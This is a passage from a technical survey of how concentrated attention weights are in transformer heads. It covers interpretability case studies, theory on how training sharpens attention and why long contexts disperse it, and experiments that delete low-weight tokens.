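Six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer spread their weight by design. A token's vector at this stage is little more than the sum of a part for the word and a part for its position. Each attention score is then roughly a sum of two terms, and its exponential is a product:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{p_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, f(x_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ depends on the token's position and $f(x_i)$ on the word. In all six heads, the positional factor decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. If it shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens and $f$ is the same for every word, the largest weight is about 0.02, the 90% count is about 115 and the effective number of tokens is about 136. The weights are less even on real text because some heads favour certain words. One favours keywords and another favours common words such as "the", though a third treats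 words much the same.

The blend works like a bag of words, a record of which words appeared recently but not in what order. Neurons in the same layer use it to detect kinds of text, such as British English or religious writing. An average over many words is much more stable evidence for this than a single word. A simplified model that treats the six heads' output as exactly such an average roughly reproduces where these neurons switch between active and inactive, but it is less accurate about how active they are.

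These heads are clear counterexamples to the claim that one token dominates a head's attention. They are less useful for studying how a head chooses among several matches, because nearly every recent word is relevant to their job. A better test is a head that has to find a particular kind of token in a text that contains several.

### Common induction tests can't detect splitting

The usual way to find induction heads is to give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Wang and colleagues used 100 tokens, drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. In roughly nine out of ten such sequences, no token occurs twice in the first half. Each token in the second half then has exactly one earlier copy, so an induction head has only one place to attend to. A high score shows that a head finds the match, but the test doesn't measure what the head does when several tokens match.

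Ordinary text contains plenty of repeated words, but an average can still hide whether a head picks one match or splits its attention among several. Luger and colleagues score induction heads by their average weight over all pairs in which the attended token follows an earlier copy of the current one. If there are three earlier copies, a head that gives one follower all its weight (1, 0 and 0) averages a third, the same as a head that splits its weight evenly.

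Descriptions of induction heads also leave open what the heads do when several tokens match. In some, the heads retrieve what followed the most recent copy of the current token, while in others they look for recent copies, in the plural.

Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads implement rules such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". A head can do this by giving A a higher score than B, the same logic as the toy model's preference orderings. They say they have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any competition between candidates. As of May 2026, the group had not tested the core of the original claim, though it had some of the best tools for doing so.

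### Equal matches share the weight

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small two-layer transformers on a task with many equally good matches. Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. There are usually two or three possible tokens. The model has to estimate each sequence's probabilities from the earlier tokens in that sequence.

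Take the sequence 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 and suppose the model must predict what comes next. The earlier 2s preceded 1, 3 and 1. If every set of probabilities was equally likely at the outset, the best estimate of the chance that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ the number of possible tokens. This gives 1 a probability of 3/6, 3 a probability of 2/6 and 2 a probability of 1/6. A head that attended only to the latest match would learn that 1 can follow 2, but nothing from the other two cases. The best estimate from that one observation would be 1/2 for token 1 and 1/4 for each of the others.

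The trained models learned to use all the cases. Heads in the first layer attended to the previous token. When the sequence ended in 2, the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2s. The models reached this solution in stages. They first predicted every token equally often, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and finally switched to the frequencies of pairs.

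Edelman and colleagues also construct a solution by hand, which shows how a softmax can select and average at once. All matching tokens get the same score, scaled by a factor $c$, and the other tokens get zero. As $c$ grows, the weight on the non-matching tokens approaches zero and the matching tokens share the rest equally, which is hard attention with ties split evenly. In the example, the tokens 1, 3 and 1 get a third each, so the head's output gives 1 a probability of 2/3 and 3 a probability of 1/3. These probabilities differ from the best estimate in a short sequence, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the context grows.

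A survey of maximum weights would misclassify a head that splits its attention equally among all matching tokens. In a sequence of 100 tokens with three possible values, about 33 tokens would match, and each would get a weight of about 0.03. The head would look diffuse even though it puts no weight on irrelevant tokens.

The experiment shows that training can produce heads that average over matches when the task rewards it. The two-signal task, where each pair of tokens had its own arbitrary answer, usually produced heads that ranked their candidates, so the task's structure seems to matter a great deal. Edelman and colleagues used fresh sequences throughout training, and *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this assumes unlimited data. With less data, a model might memorise particular chains instead of learning to average.

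GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, has two heads in its first layer that give nearly all their attention weight to copies of the current token. One spreads it almost evenly over copies at any distance, and the other attends only to nearby copies. If a word has already appeared four times, the first head would give each copy about a quarter of the weight, so its maximum weight is again low even though it selects the copies very accurately.

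The Qwen3 retrieval heads also spread their attention over more tokens when a text contains more candidates. Zhou and colleagues compared a search for a single hidden fact with one that included similar facts as decoys. With decoys, the average number of tokens kept per retrieval head rose from 469 to 2,462 in contexts of 32K tokens, and from 1,127 to 3,316 at 64K. The method keeps enough tokens to cover at least 0.9 of the attention weight, so much of the increase probably reflects broader attention. The heads could be splitting weight among the decoys, or scattering it elsewhere because the search is more uncertain.

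### Other heads can decide which match wins

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers also have more than one candidate, because either person might receive the drink. They attend more to Mary because the S-inhibition heads alter their queries at the last word, which lowers the scores for John. When Wang and colleagues replaced that signal with one from a sentence with three unrelated names, the name movers gave more weight to the first John and less to Mary. The name movers therefore depend on other heads to select between the names.

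The signal has two parts, one for the name itself and one for the position of its first occurrence. The researchers reversed the parts separately and together, and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John.

| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Random | 2.45 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.77 |
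| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing both parts of the signal made the name movers attend to John and copy that name. Changing only one part affected their attention less. The two effects roughly add up, so the outcome shifts gradually as the signal changes, whereas a strict selection rule would have switched abruptly from Mary to John.

Some heads in the same model split their weight between the two names. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads they examined resembled the name movers, but two gave Mary and the first John equal weight and copied both. Individually, these heads matter little for the task, which may be why they can split their weight.

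The S-inhibition heads can also have several matches, though they usually have one. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, both names were repeated, and the heads attended to the second Mary as well as the second John. The model then preferred John 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding an extra John instead of an extra Mary lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the longer text didn't cause the increase. Wang and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in these sentences.

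### Counting favours the latest item

Counting is a natural place to look for heads that pool evidence evenly. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. The basic version had 40 letters, split about 22 to 18. Every occurrence should count equally, so a single head could solve the task by attending equally to all the letters and comparing what it copied.

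In four Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the heads that responded to the letters put most of their attention to letters on the last one, with a smaller peak at the first and little in between, when measured from the position where the model answers. Without written reasoning, the models performed close to chance, and their answers depended mostly on the final letters.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, all the letters influenced the answer almost equally, even though attention from the final position still fell mainly on the first and last letters. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, attention moved along the sequence as the model counted, and the final answer attended partly to the counts the model had written. The model had combined the evidence over many query positions rather than at a single one.

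This doesn't show that a head picks the latest match. The curves average over heads, trials and models, so individual heads may behave differently. The last letter's vector could also contain a running count from earlier layers, in which case attending to it would be a sensible way to use all the letters. The peak at the first letter may partly reflect heads' general tendency to attend to early tokens. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a task requiring pooling has a head that pools evenly.

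Xue and colleagues mention a similar preference for recent items in few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples before the question. That preference appears in the models' answers and doesn't necessarily come from any one head's attention weights.

### One head, several jobs

A head can also switch between unrelated jobs, so how concentrated its attention is at one position may not predict how concentrated it is at another. Researchers studied this in one head of a four-layer model that has attention heads but no other processing layers. They sorted about five million rows of the head's attention weights, taken from 5,000 prompts of web text and code. They classified a row only if one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

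The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens. The next most common rows were those where it attended to the markers at the start and end of a text, and those that fit no category. Some rows mixed attention to preceding tokens with induction. The query token didn't determine what the head did. At two kinds of line break followed by indentation, about 87% of rows fit none of the simple categories.

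The researchers then tested three behaviours by forcing the head to attend only to the start marker at the relevant position.

| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, normal → forced | Probability of correct token, normal → forced |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

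All three behaviours affect the model's predictions. The head has a resting state and more than one active state, and the active states differ in which tokens they target and how many they involve.

Luger and colleagues found a cleaner example in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described a head that attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. On ordinary text, the same head also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It joins the pieces of years too. The model splits 1776 into 1 and 776, and the head attends from 776 to 1. The vectors for these three behaviors form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

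When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this odd limit in examples of the head's attention.

Separate modes did not appear in every head. One head that had looked specialized for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions also helps repeat other content that the model has marked as relevant in ordinary text. Its vectors form one continuous cloud, so how many jobs it has, and whether it switches between them, depends on how broadly one defines a job.

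### A graded response to a country's name

The passage about Zambia described earlier, in which the weight from a country's name to one word depended on the country, comes from a third head in Claude Haiku 3.5. This head attended to the word "a" in a phrase about having a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from that word to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia to that word.

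The head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues confirmed this with 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. This is strong evidence of a preference, but it doesn't show how much more attention the foreign city got.

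The median weight of 0.27 for the other African countries is evidence against a strict switch, which would have given most of them a weight close to either Ivory Coast's 0.87 or Zambia's 0.08. A weight $\alpha$ means that the token's score exceeds the combined score of all the others by $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. This lead is 1.9 for Ivory Coast, −1.0 at the median and −2.4 for Zambia, so the median country is about a third of the way from Zambia to Ivory Coast. Score differences of a few points are enough to make the weights look like "on" and "off" when one compares only the extremes.

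The test covers one head and one passage. The researchers also write that many of the examples where the head is most active don't fit their explanation well, so they may have isolated only part of what it does.

### Examples with high weights exaggerate concentration

The researchers noticed Ivory Coast because it was in a passage where the head had an unusually high weight. Choosing examples this way makes heads look sharper than they are, especially heads whose weights vary a lot.

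Suppose one head's maximum attention weight varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 across 10,000 query positions, and another's is close to 0.9 everywhere. The first head's top 20 examples will typically all have maximum weights of nearly 0.9, so the two heads would look equally sharp in those examples, although the first averages only 0.5. Searching more text makes the top examples more extreme. Choosing top examples would also favour positions near the start of a text, where few tokens compete for weight, unless the researcher corrected for context length.

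Hand-written prompts introduce a different bias. The sentences about Mary and John all give the name movers something to copy, which ordinary text rarely does, and they usually make one answer clearly correct. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) argue that crafted prompts remove variation that matters in practice, so they collect attention patterns from completions of real Java code instead.

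Measurements on real text can still be biased. To train the model that recognises attention patterns, Katzy and colleagues kept only patterns from correct predictions, because they didn't know whether errors come with unusual attention. If heads split their weight more often when a model is about to make a mistake, this filter would remove some of the splits. A fair estimate of concentration needs randomly chosen query positions, including ones where the head has nothing to do and ones where the model is wrong.

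## Why does training sharpen attention, and why does long context blunt it?

An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly because its random query and key matrices give all tokens similar scores. Training sharpens attention by widening the gaps between scores. A longer context adds competing tokens, so the gaps must be larger to keep attention equally sharp. Most theoretical results on these effects come from simplified models, but a few rest on measurements of real ones.

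### Larger parameters mean larger score gaps

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 copies of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, saved at successive points in its training. The norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Their relative sizes changed less and less, so late in training the parameters mostly grew in fixed proportion to one another.

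Each attention score is a product of the query and key matrices, so doubling both multiplies every score gap by four, provided the incoming vectors keep their length. A gap of 1 between two tokens, which splits their weight 73 to 27, becomes a gap of 4, which splits it 98 to 2. If this growth never stopped, every row of weights would approach hard attention, with exact ties sharing the weight equally. Merrill and colleagues call this limit saturation and prove that a network approaches it if all its parameters grow indefinitely at the same rate.

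To see how close real models come to the limit, they multiplied all the parameters by 1,000 and compared each token's vector before and after. In the last layers of T5 and XLNet, another language model, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained for longer, it was 0.65 in the last layer and 0.94 in the layer before it. But a token's vector also contains output from the rest of the network, so these similarities don't show how close the attention weights are to the limit.

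Two small models with 12 heads per layer, trained on newspaper text, reached a similarity of 1.00. When these models' parameters were scaled up, most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number visible. Parameter growth therefore doesn't make every head attend to a single token, because a head whose scores are almost exactly equal keeps averaging. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks parameters slightly at each step. In preliminary tests, very strong weight decay stopped the growth, but ordinary settings did not.

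### Why gradient descent can favour one token

Scaling up the parameters explains why existing gaps widen, but not why training would favour one token in the first place. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues studied this in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), using a model with a single adjustable query $p$ and a yes-or-no answer for each input. In the main results, the model reads its answer from the head's output in a way fixed in advance, so a fixed number $u_t$ measures how strongly each token's content supports the correct answer. The loss falls whenever the attention-weighted average of these numbers rises.

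With two tokens, the argument takes only a few lines. If the first token has the higher payoff and leads by a score gap $g$, its weight is $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ and the average payoff is

$$u = \alpha u_1 + (1-\alpha)u_2, \qquad \frac{du}{dg} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(u_1-u_2)$$

The derivative is positive for every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and no finite gap minimizes it. Since $g = p\cdot(k_1-k_2)$, each training step moves $p$ along $k_1-k_2$. The length of $p$ grows without limit while its direction converges.

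With more tokens and more training inputs, $p$ has to put the chosen token ahead of all its rivals in every input. The direction it settles on is that of the shortest vector satisfying

$$p\cdot(k_{\text{chosen}} - k_t) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every rival } t \text{ in every input}$$

For a given length of $p$, this direction gives the largest possible lead over the closest rival, hence the term "max-margin". Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the best such direction from any starting point, but their proof covers only a single training input whose other tokens all have the same payoff. In general, gradient descent can settle on a token that beats only its closest rivals, and the proof for this case requires $p$ to start near the corresponding direction.

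Convergence is also slow, because the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ shrinks as the weight approaches 1. If the loss falls in proportion to the average payoff and the steps are small and constant, going from an even split to a weight of 0.99 takes about eight times as long as going to 0.9, and going to 0.999 takes about nine times as long as going to 0.99. Training runs end after a finite number of steps, so even a head in this ideal situation may stop well short of 1.

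The argument assumes that one token is best. An average can't exceed its largest member, so if the loss rewards only a higher average payoff, any weight on a worse token lowers that average. If the target lies halfway between two tokens' values, as in the Markov chain task described earlier, the loss is lowest at an even split and training doesn't push their attention scores apart. When Tarzanagh and colleagues analyze training the query and the readout together, they explicitly assume that mixing in other tokens makes the inputs harder to classify. The theory therefore doesn't show how often heads in a language model have a single best token.

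They also trained a vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs. The attention from its classification token became more concentrated as the norm of the last layer's query-key matrix grew. This fits the theory, but the concentration and the norm could have changed together for other reasons. The attention map also averaged twelve heads, so it doesn't show how each head changed.

### Learning to find one informative token

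*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a related task in which the head doesn't always identify the best token. Each sequence contains one token with a signal among tokens of pure noise, and several heads have to recover it together. The signal varies between sequences along a few fixed directions. The model's output is the plain average of the heads' outputs.

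Training went through two phases. In the first, all the heads quickly aligned with the signal's average direction and behaved alike. In the second, they began to specialise in different variations of the signal. In a simulation with two heads, ten tokens per sequence and vectors of length 10,000, the first phase began at about time 1 and the second at about time 10, in the theory's rescaled time units. The number of training examples needed is proportional to the vector length $D$ for the first phase and to $D \log D$ for the second.

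For long vectors, the loss in this task reduces to a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j \left(\delta_j - \bar\alpha_j\right)^2$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 for the informative token and 0 for the others, and $\bar\alpha_j$ is token $j$'s weight averaged over the heads. The best $\bar\alpha_j$ is the probability that token $j$ is the informative one, given the whole sequence. If that probability is 70%, the ideal weight is 0.7, and a weight of 0.99 would increase the expected loss. So even when exactly one token matters, training should favour putting nearly all the weight on it only if the model can identify it with near-certainty.

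Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax heads generally can't reach the lowest possible loss, because a head that matches nothing in a sequence still adds noise to the average. Normalising all the heads together fixes this, since a head with a strong match then outweighs the rest. The model they study is very artificial, but attention sinks appear to solve the same problem in language models.

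*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) tracked how heads developed in a small but more conventional transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer. The model had to follow chains of up to four links, where each link meant either counting back a number of positions or looking up a matching letter. The heads began with nearly even attention, and accuracy peaked once they attended either purely by position or purely by symbol. The model learned position chains one link at a time. It learned letter chains of all lengths at about the same time, because the last head these needed appeared in the final layer.

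Neither kind of head has to concentrate on one token. A symbolic head's weights follow the tokens when they change places, but the head could still split its weight evenly among several tokens. The study is therefore evidence that learning these tasks gives heads definite roles, but weaker evidence that it makes them all-or-nothing.

### When attention becomes too sharp

Attention that sharpens too fast can ruin a training run. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues tracked attention entropy, averaged over all heads and query positions, in vision, translation, speech and language models (*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, 2023). They found that very low entropy tended to coincide with an unstable or diverging loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision model, attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

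To test whether low entropy was a cause of instability, they multiplied a vision model's attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than without the change. Multiplying the scores also changes the size of the gradients, so the experiment links instability more firmly to a sudden increase in scores than to low entropy itself.

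Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the entropy of a row of $n$ tokens, which in terms of a margin $g$ is

$$H \ge \ln\left(1+(n-1)e^{-g}\right) + \frac{g\,(n-1)}{e^{g}+n-1}, \qquad g = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

The quantity $\sigma$ combines the largest factors by which the query-key matrix and the inputs can stretch a vector. The lower limit on entropy equals the entropy of a row in which one token's score exceeds $n-1$ equal scores by $g$, the case used earlier to calculate margins. For 1,000 tokens, the lowest possible entropy is 6.4 nats when $\sigma$ is 5, 0.48 when it is 10, and 0.00004 when it is 20. Moderate growth in the matrices can therefore shift a head from attending almost evenly to attending to a single token.

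Their remedy divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, then multiplies it by a learned number, so that this stretching factor can change only gradually. Training a vision model with the usual method diverged under seven of eight hyperparameter settings, but it converged under all eight with the remedy. Fixing the stretching factor at 1, without the learned number, cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, from 82.2% to 69.8%. That restriction applied to all the matrices, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to attention alone.

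Query-key normalisation is a more direct way to limit the scores. The model rescales each query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. With 64 dimensions, a standard length of 8 and the usual division by 8, every score lies between −8 and 8. Attention can still be sharp within this range. If the top token scores 8 and all the others score 0, it can keep 0.9 of the weight with about 330 other tokens present. If the others all score −8, it can keep that share with nearly a million present. Models often learn a multiplier for the normalised vectors, which can widen the range.

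Training can also compensate for a change in temperature. *MultiMax* (Zhou, Fritz and Keuper, 2024) trained a small image classifier at different attention temperatures. Accuracy was about 80% for temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and 79.5% at 10, probably because the model could learn larger queries and keys to offset the smaller scores. At a temperature of 0.1, accuracy was only 5.1%. The model could in principle have learned smaller queries and keys, so the failure suggests that very sharp attention hampered learning from the start.

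### If scores are bounded, weights must disperse

Suppose all the scores at a query position lie within a range $\delta$, from lowest to highest. The top token gets the most weight if every rival has the lowest possible score, so with $n$ visible tokens

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1} < \frac{e^{\delta}}{n} \quad (n>1,\ \delta>0)$$

If $\delta$ stays fixed, the ceiling eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$. The table shows what happens with a range of 10, in the best case and when the rivals' scores are in the middle of the range.

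| Visible tokens | Top weight, rivals 10 points below | Top weight, rivals 5 points below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.00015 |

A logit range of 10 hardly limits the head at 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 no token can receive more than 18% of the weight. This maximum weight falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ only when the context is much longer than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, tokens. Dispersed attention can still be uneven, because the top token can receive up to about 22,000 times the uniform share of $1/n$.

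*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves that scores stay within a fixed range in transformers with a finite vocabulary. The number of possible input vectors is finite, and each layer applies a continuous function or takes a weighted average, so the vectors can't grow without limit however long the text is. The result applies to trained language models, but only to heads that attend to the whole context, because a head that sees only a fixed window of recent tokens doesn't have more tokens to divide its attention among as the text gets longer.

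Whether dispersion matters at practical lengths depends on the range. The same paper measured it in two Google models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Smallest range | Average range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1 | 5.8 | 32.7 |

To give one of 4,000 tokens a weight of 0.9, a head needs a range of at least 10.5. At the average range in either model, the top token could get at most about 8% of the weight. The paper gives spreads of 2.05 and 2.61 around these averages. If those are standard deviations across heads, at most about 15% of the heads in Gemma 2B and 24% in Gemma 7B could have a range that large. This would be fairly strong evidence against a single token dominating at query positions that see the whole file.

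These ranges are hard to reconcile with the strong attention sinks in other models. An average weight of 0.71 on the first token, as in Llama 3.1 8B, would require a range of at least 9.2 in a context of 4,000 tokens. The models and texts differ, and one code file is a small sample, so the measurement is worth repeating on ordinary text with the start token included. The widest range in Gemma 7B would allow a weight of 0.9 on one token even with 18 trillion other tokens in the context, so the theorem doesn't limit that head in practice.

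In the paper's clearest experiment, a toy model with a single attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and was then tested on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, while the attention weights spread out. In Gemma 2B, attention entropy in the first layer also changed when the model had to find the maximum in longer lists.

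The researchers tried to restore sharpness by lowering the temperature when entropy was high, without retraining the head. This raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7%, but the gain was no more than four points at any size. One reason for the small gains is that the largest item didn't always have the highest score, and in those cases sharper attention puts more weight on the wrong item. The adjustment also worked poorly on Gemma 2B without retraining, because numbers there often span several tokens, and putting all the weight on one token would lose part of the number. When they fine-tuned Gemma with the adjustment, it did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

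### Scaling the scores with context length

If the required margin grows with $\ln n$, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by something that grows at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $c \ln n$, where each head learns its own $c$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{(c\ln n)s_j}}{\sum_l e^{(c\ln n)s_l}} = \frac{n^{c s_j}}{\sum_l n^{c s_l}}$$

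A token with a lead of $g$ gets $n^{cg}$ times the weight of each rival. If $g$ is greater than $1/c$, this ratio grows faster than the number of rivals, so the token keeps most of the weight at any length. With $c$ at 0.43, a lead of 5 gives the top token more than 0.999 of the weight at both 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. Ordinary softmax gives it 0.13 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0015 at 100,000.

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a language model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve, which is good evidence that a language model benefits from sharper scores in longer contexts, at least at that scale.

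In the main experiment, models of the same size trained on about 419 billion tokens. Logarithmic scaling lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but in contexts up to about ten times the training length, the models with it predicted text much better and retrieved hidden facts reasonably well. For these tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training. The ordinary model then did worse even on short texts, so dispersion may not explain all of its difficulty with long ones.

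Adding the scaling after training worked less well. Nakanishi set $c$ to 0.168 so that the multiplier would average 1 across the training lengths. The model then performed poorly in short contexts, where the multiplier shrinks the scores (it is only 0.39 at ten tokens). In an independent test, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that models trained with the scaling were better at finding a passkey in long texts for almost every position encoding tested.

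Theorists disagree about how fast the multiplier should grow. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues found a critical rate of $\ln n$ in a simplified model. If the multiplier grows much more slowly, the tokens' vectors all collapse to one direction, and if it grows much faster, each token attends only to itself. They present this as justification for the scaling in Alibaba's Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Other analyses give rates from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$.

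Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to how many other tokens score close to the top one. If every other token scores at least a fixed distance below the top, $\ln n$ is the right growth rate for the multiplier. If the scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, the gap between the top two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the multiplier has to grow in proportion to $n$ to separate them. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that the right rate depends on the keys closest to the query and can be a power of $n$. No single scaling rule therefore guarantees that every head picks out one token.

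Scaling also changes how a head splits its weight among matches. With ordinary softmax, a score gap of 0.5 splits the weight between two matches 62 to 38 at any length. If $c$ is 0.43, the same gap splits it about 82 to 18 at 1,000 tokens and 92 to 8 at 100,000. Scaling therefore reduces the weight on irrelevant tokens, but also makes the head less likely to blend relevant ones.

Limited numerical precision can make sharp attention exactly hard. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) shows that, with logarithmic scaling and values below $2^{-b}$ rounded to zero, this happens once the context length $n$ reaches $2^{b/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between scores. With $b$ at 8, the threshold is 256 tokens for a gap of 1 and about 65,000 for a gap of 0.5. For a gap of 0.1 it is about $10^{24}$, so the result implies little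 about near-ties. It also concerns idealised one-layer models.

### Giving irrelevant tokens exactly zero

A head can also avoid dispersion if it gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Entmax is a family of functions that do this, and its simplest member, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score:

$$\alpha_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

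Suppose two tokens score 3 and 2.5 and a thousand others score 0. Sparsemax sets a threshold of 2.25, so the first two tokens get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the rest get nothing. Softmax would give the first two only about 0.02 and 0.01. Adding a million more tokens with a score of 0 wouldn't change the sparsemax weights. Sparsemax can still divide attention among several tokens, but a token that scores at least 1 above the next takes all the weight.

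*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* uses a version of entmax that adjusts its sparsity to the context length. On a synthetic recall task, it reached 95.3% accuracy at 1,000 times the training length, far above softmax. In small language models with 420 million parameters, trained on contexts of 2,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 97.4% at 16,000 tokens.

Attention functions that produce exact zeros have drawbacks. A token well below the threshold provides no training signal, so a head that wrongly ignores it can't easily learn to attend to it. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a transformer for tabular data, these functions also need special implementations that don't work with the standard fast software for softmax attention.

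Zhou and colleagues propose a function called MultiMax that can widen the gaps among low scores, which pushes irrelevant tokens towards zero, and narrow the gaps among high scores, so that several relevant tokens can share the weight. The model learns how much of each to do. In their experiment, every layer except the first two learned to do both, so training led these layers to separate relevant tokens sharply from irrelevant ones while spreading weight more evenly among the relevant tokens.

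## Does a model still work when each head may use only a few tokens?

A thousand tokens with weights of 0.0003 together receive 30% of a head's attention, but the weights alone don't show whether the model depends on those tokens. Researchers can find out by deleting the small weights and measuring how much worse the model performs. Some have done this to already trained models, which tests whether a model uses its small weights. Others have trained or retrained models under a similar restriction, which tests whether a model could do its task without them. The two tests can give different results, sometimes within a single paper.

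### What deleting tokens does to a head

Suppose a head drops some of its tokens and rescales the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. If the dropped tokens held a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, the head's output changes from $o$ to $o'$, and

$$o' - o = \varepsilon\,(\bar v_{\text{kept}} - \bar v_{\text{dropped}})$$

where $\bar v_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{dropped}}$ are the weighted averages of the values in the two groups. The change depends on how much weight the head loses and on how different the dropped content is. If the two averages are the same, the head can drop half its weight without any effect. In the worst case, as Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration*, prove, no entry of the output changes by more than $2\varepsilon$ times the largest entry in any value vector. Deleting 1% of the weight is therefore fairly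 safe, but deleting 30% may not be.

The first token complicates these tests. In the earlier example, a head gives the first token a weight of 0.7 and one other word a weight of 0.3. Their values are 0.1 and 1, so the output is 0.37. If the head keeps only the token with the highest weight, it keeps the first token, where it puts spare attention, and loses the word it was copying. Its output falls to 0.10. A limit of one token can therefore damage a model even if every head retrieves a single word.

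### Unchanged models tolerate large cuts until few tokens remain

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, deleted the lowest-scoring tokens at every query position in every head and layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without retraining the model, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text in blocks of 2,048 tokens. The token counts below are calculated from the fraction of tokens they kept.

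| Share of visible tokens kept | Average number kept | Number kept at the end of a block | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 1,024 | 0.13% |
| 25% | 256 | 512 | 0.83% |
| 1% | 11 | 21 | 90% |

Removing the lower-scoring half of each head's tokens barely affects the model on this text, and removing three quarters worsens performance by less than 1%. With only 1% left, the model performs far worse. In that condition, every head keeps exactly one token at each of the first 100 positions in a block, so the experiment tests a one-token limit at about 5% of the query positions.

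Small limits seem to do much less harm in Chen and colleagues' own experiment. They gave three unchanged models (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral Nemo 12B and Phi 3.5 Mini) 32,768 tokens of essays and had them generate another 1,024. They limited each head to its top 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Perplexity rose markedly only at 4, the only limit they tried below 16.

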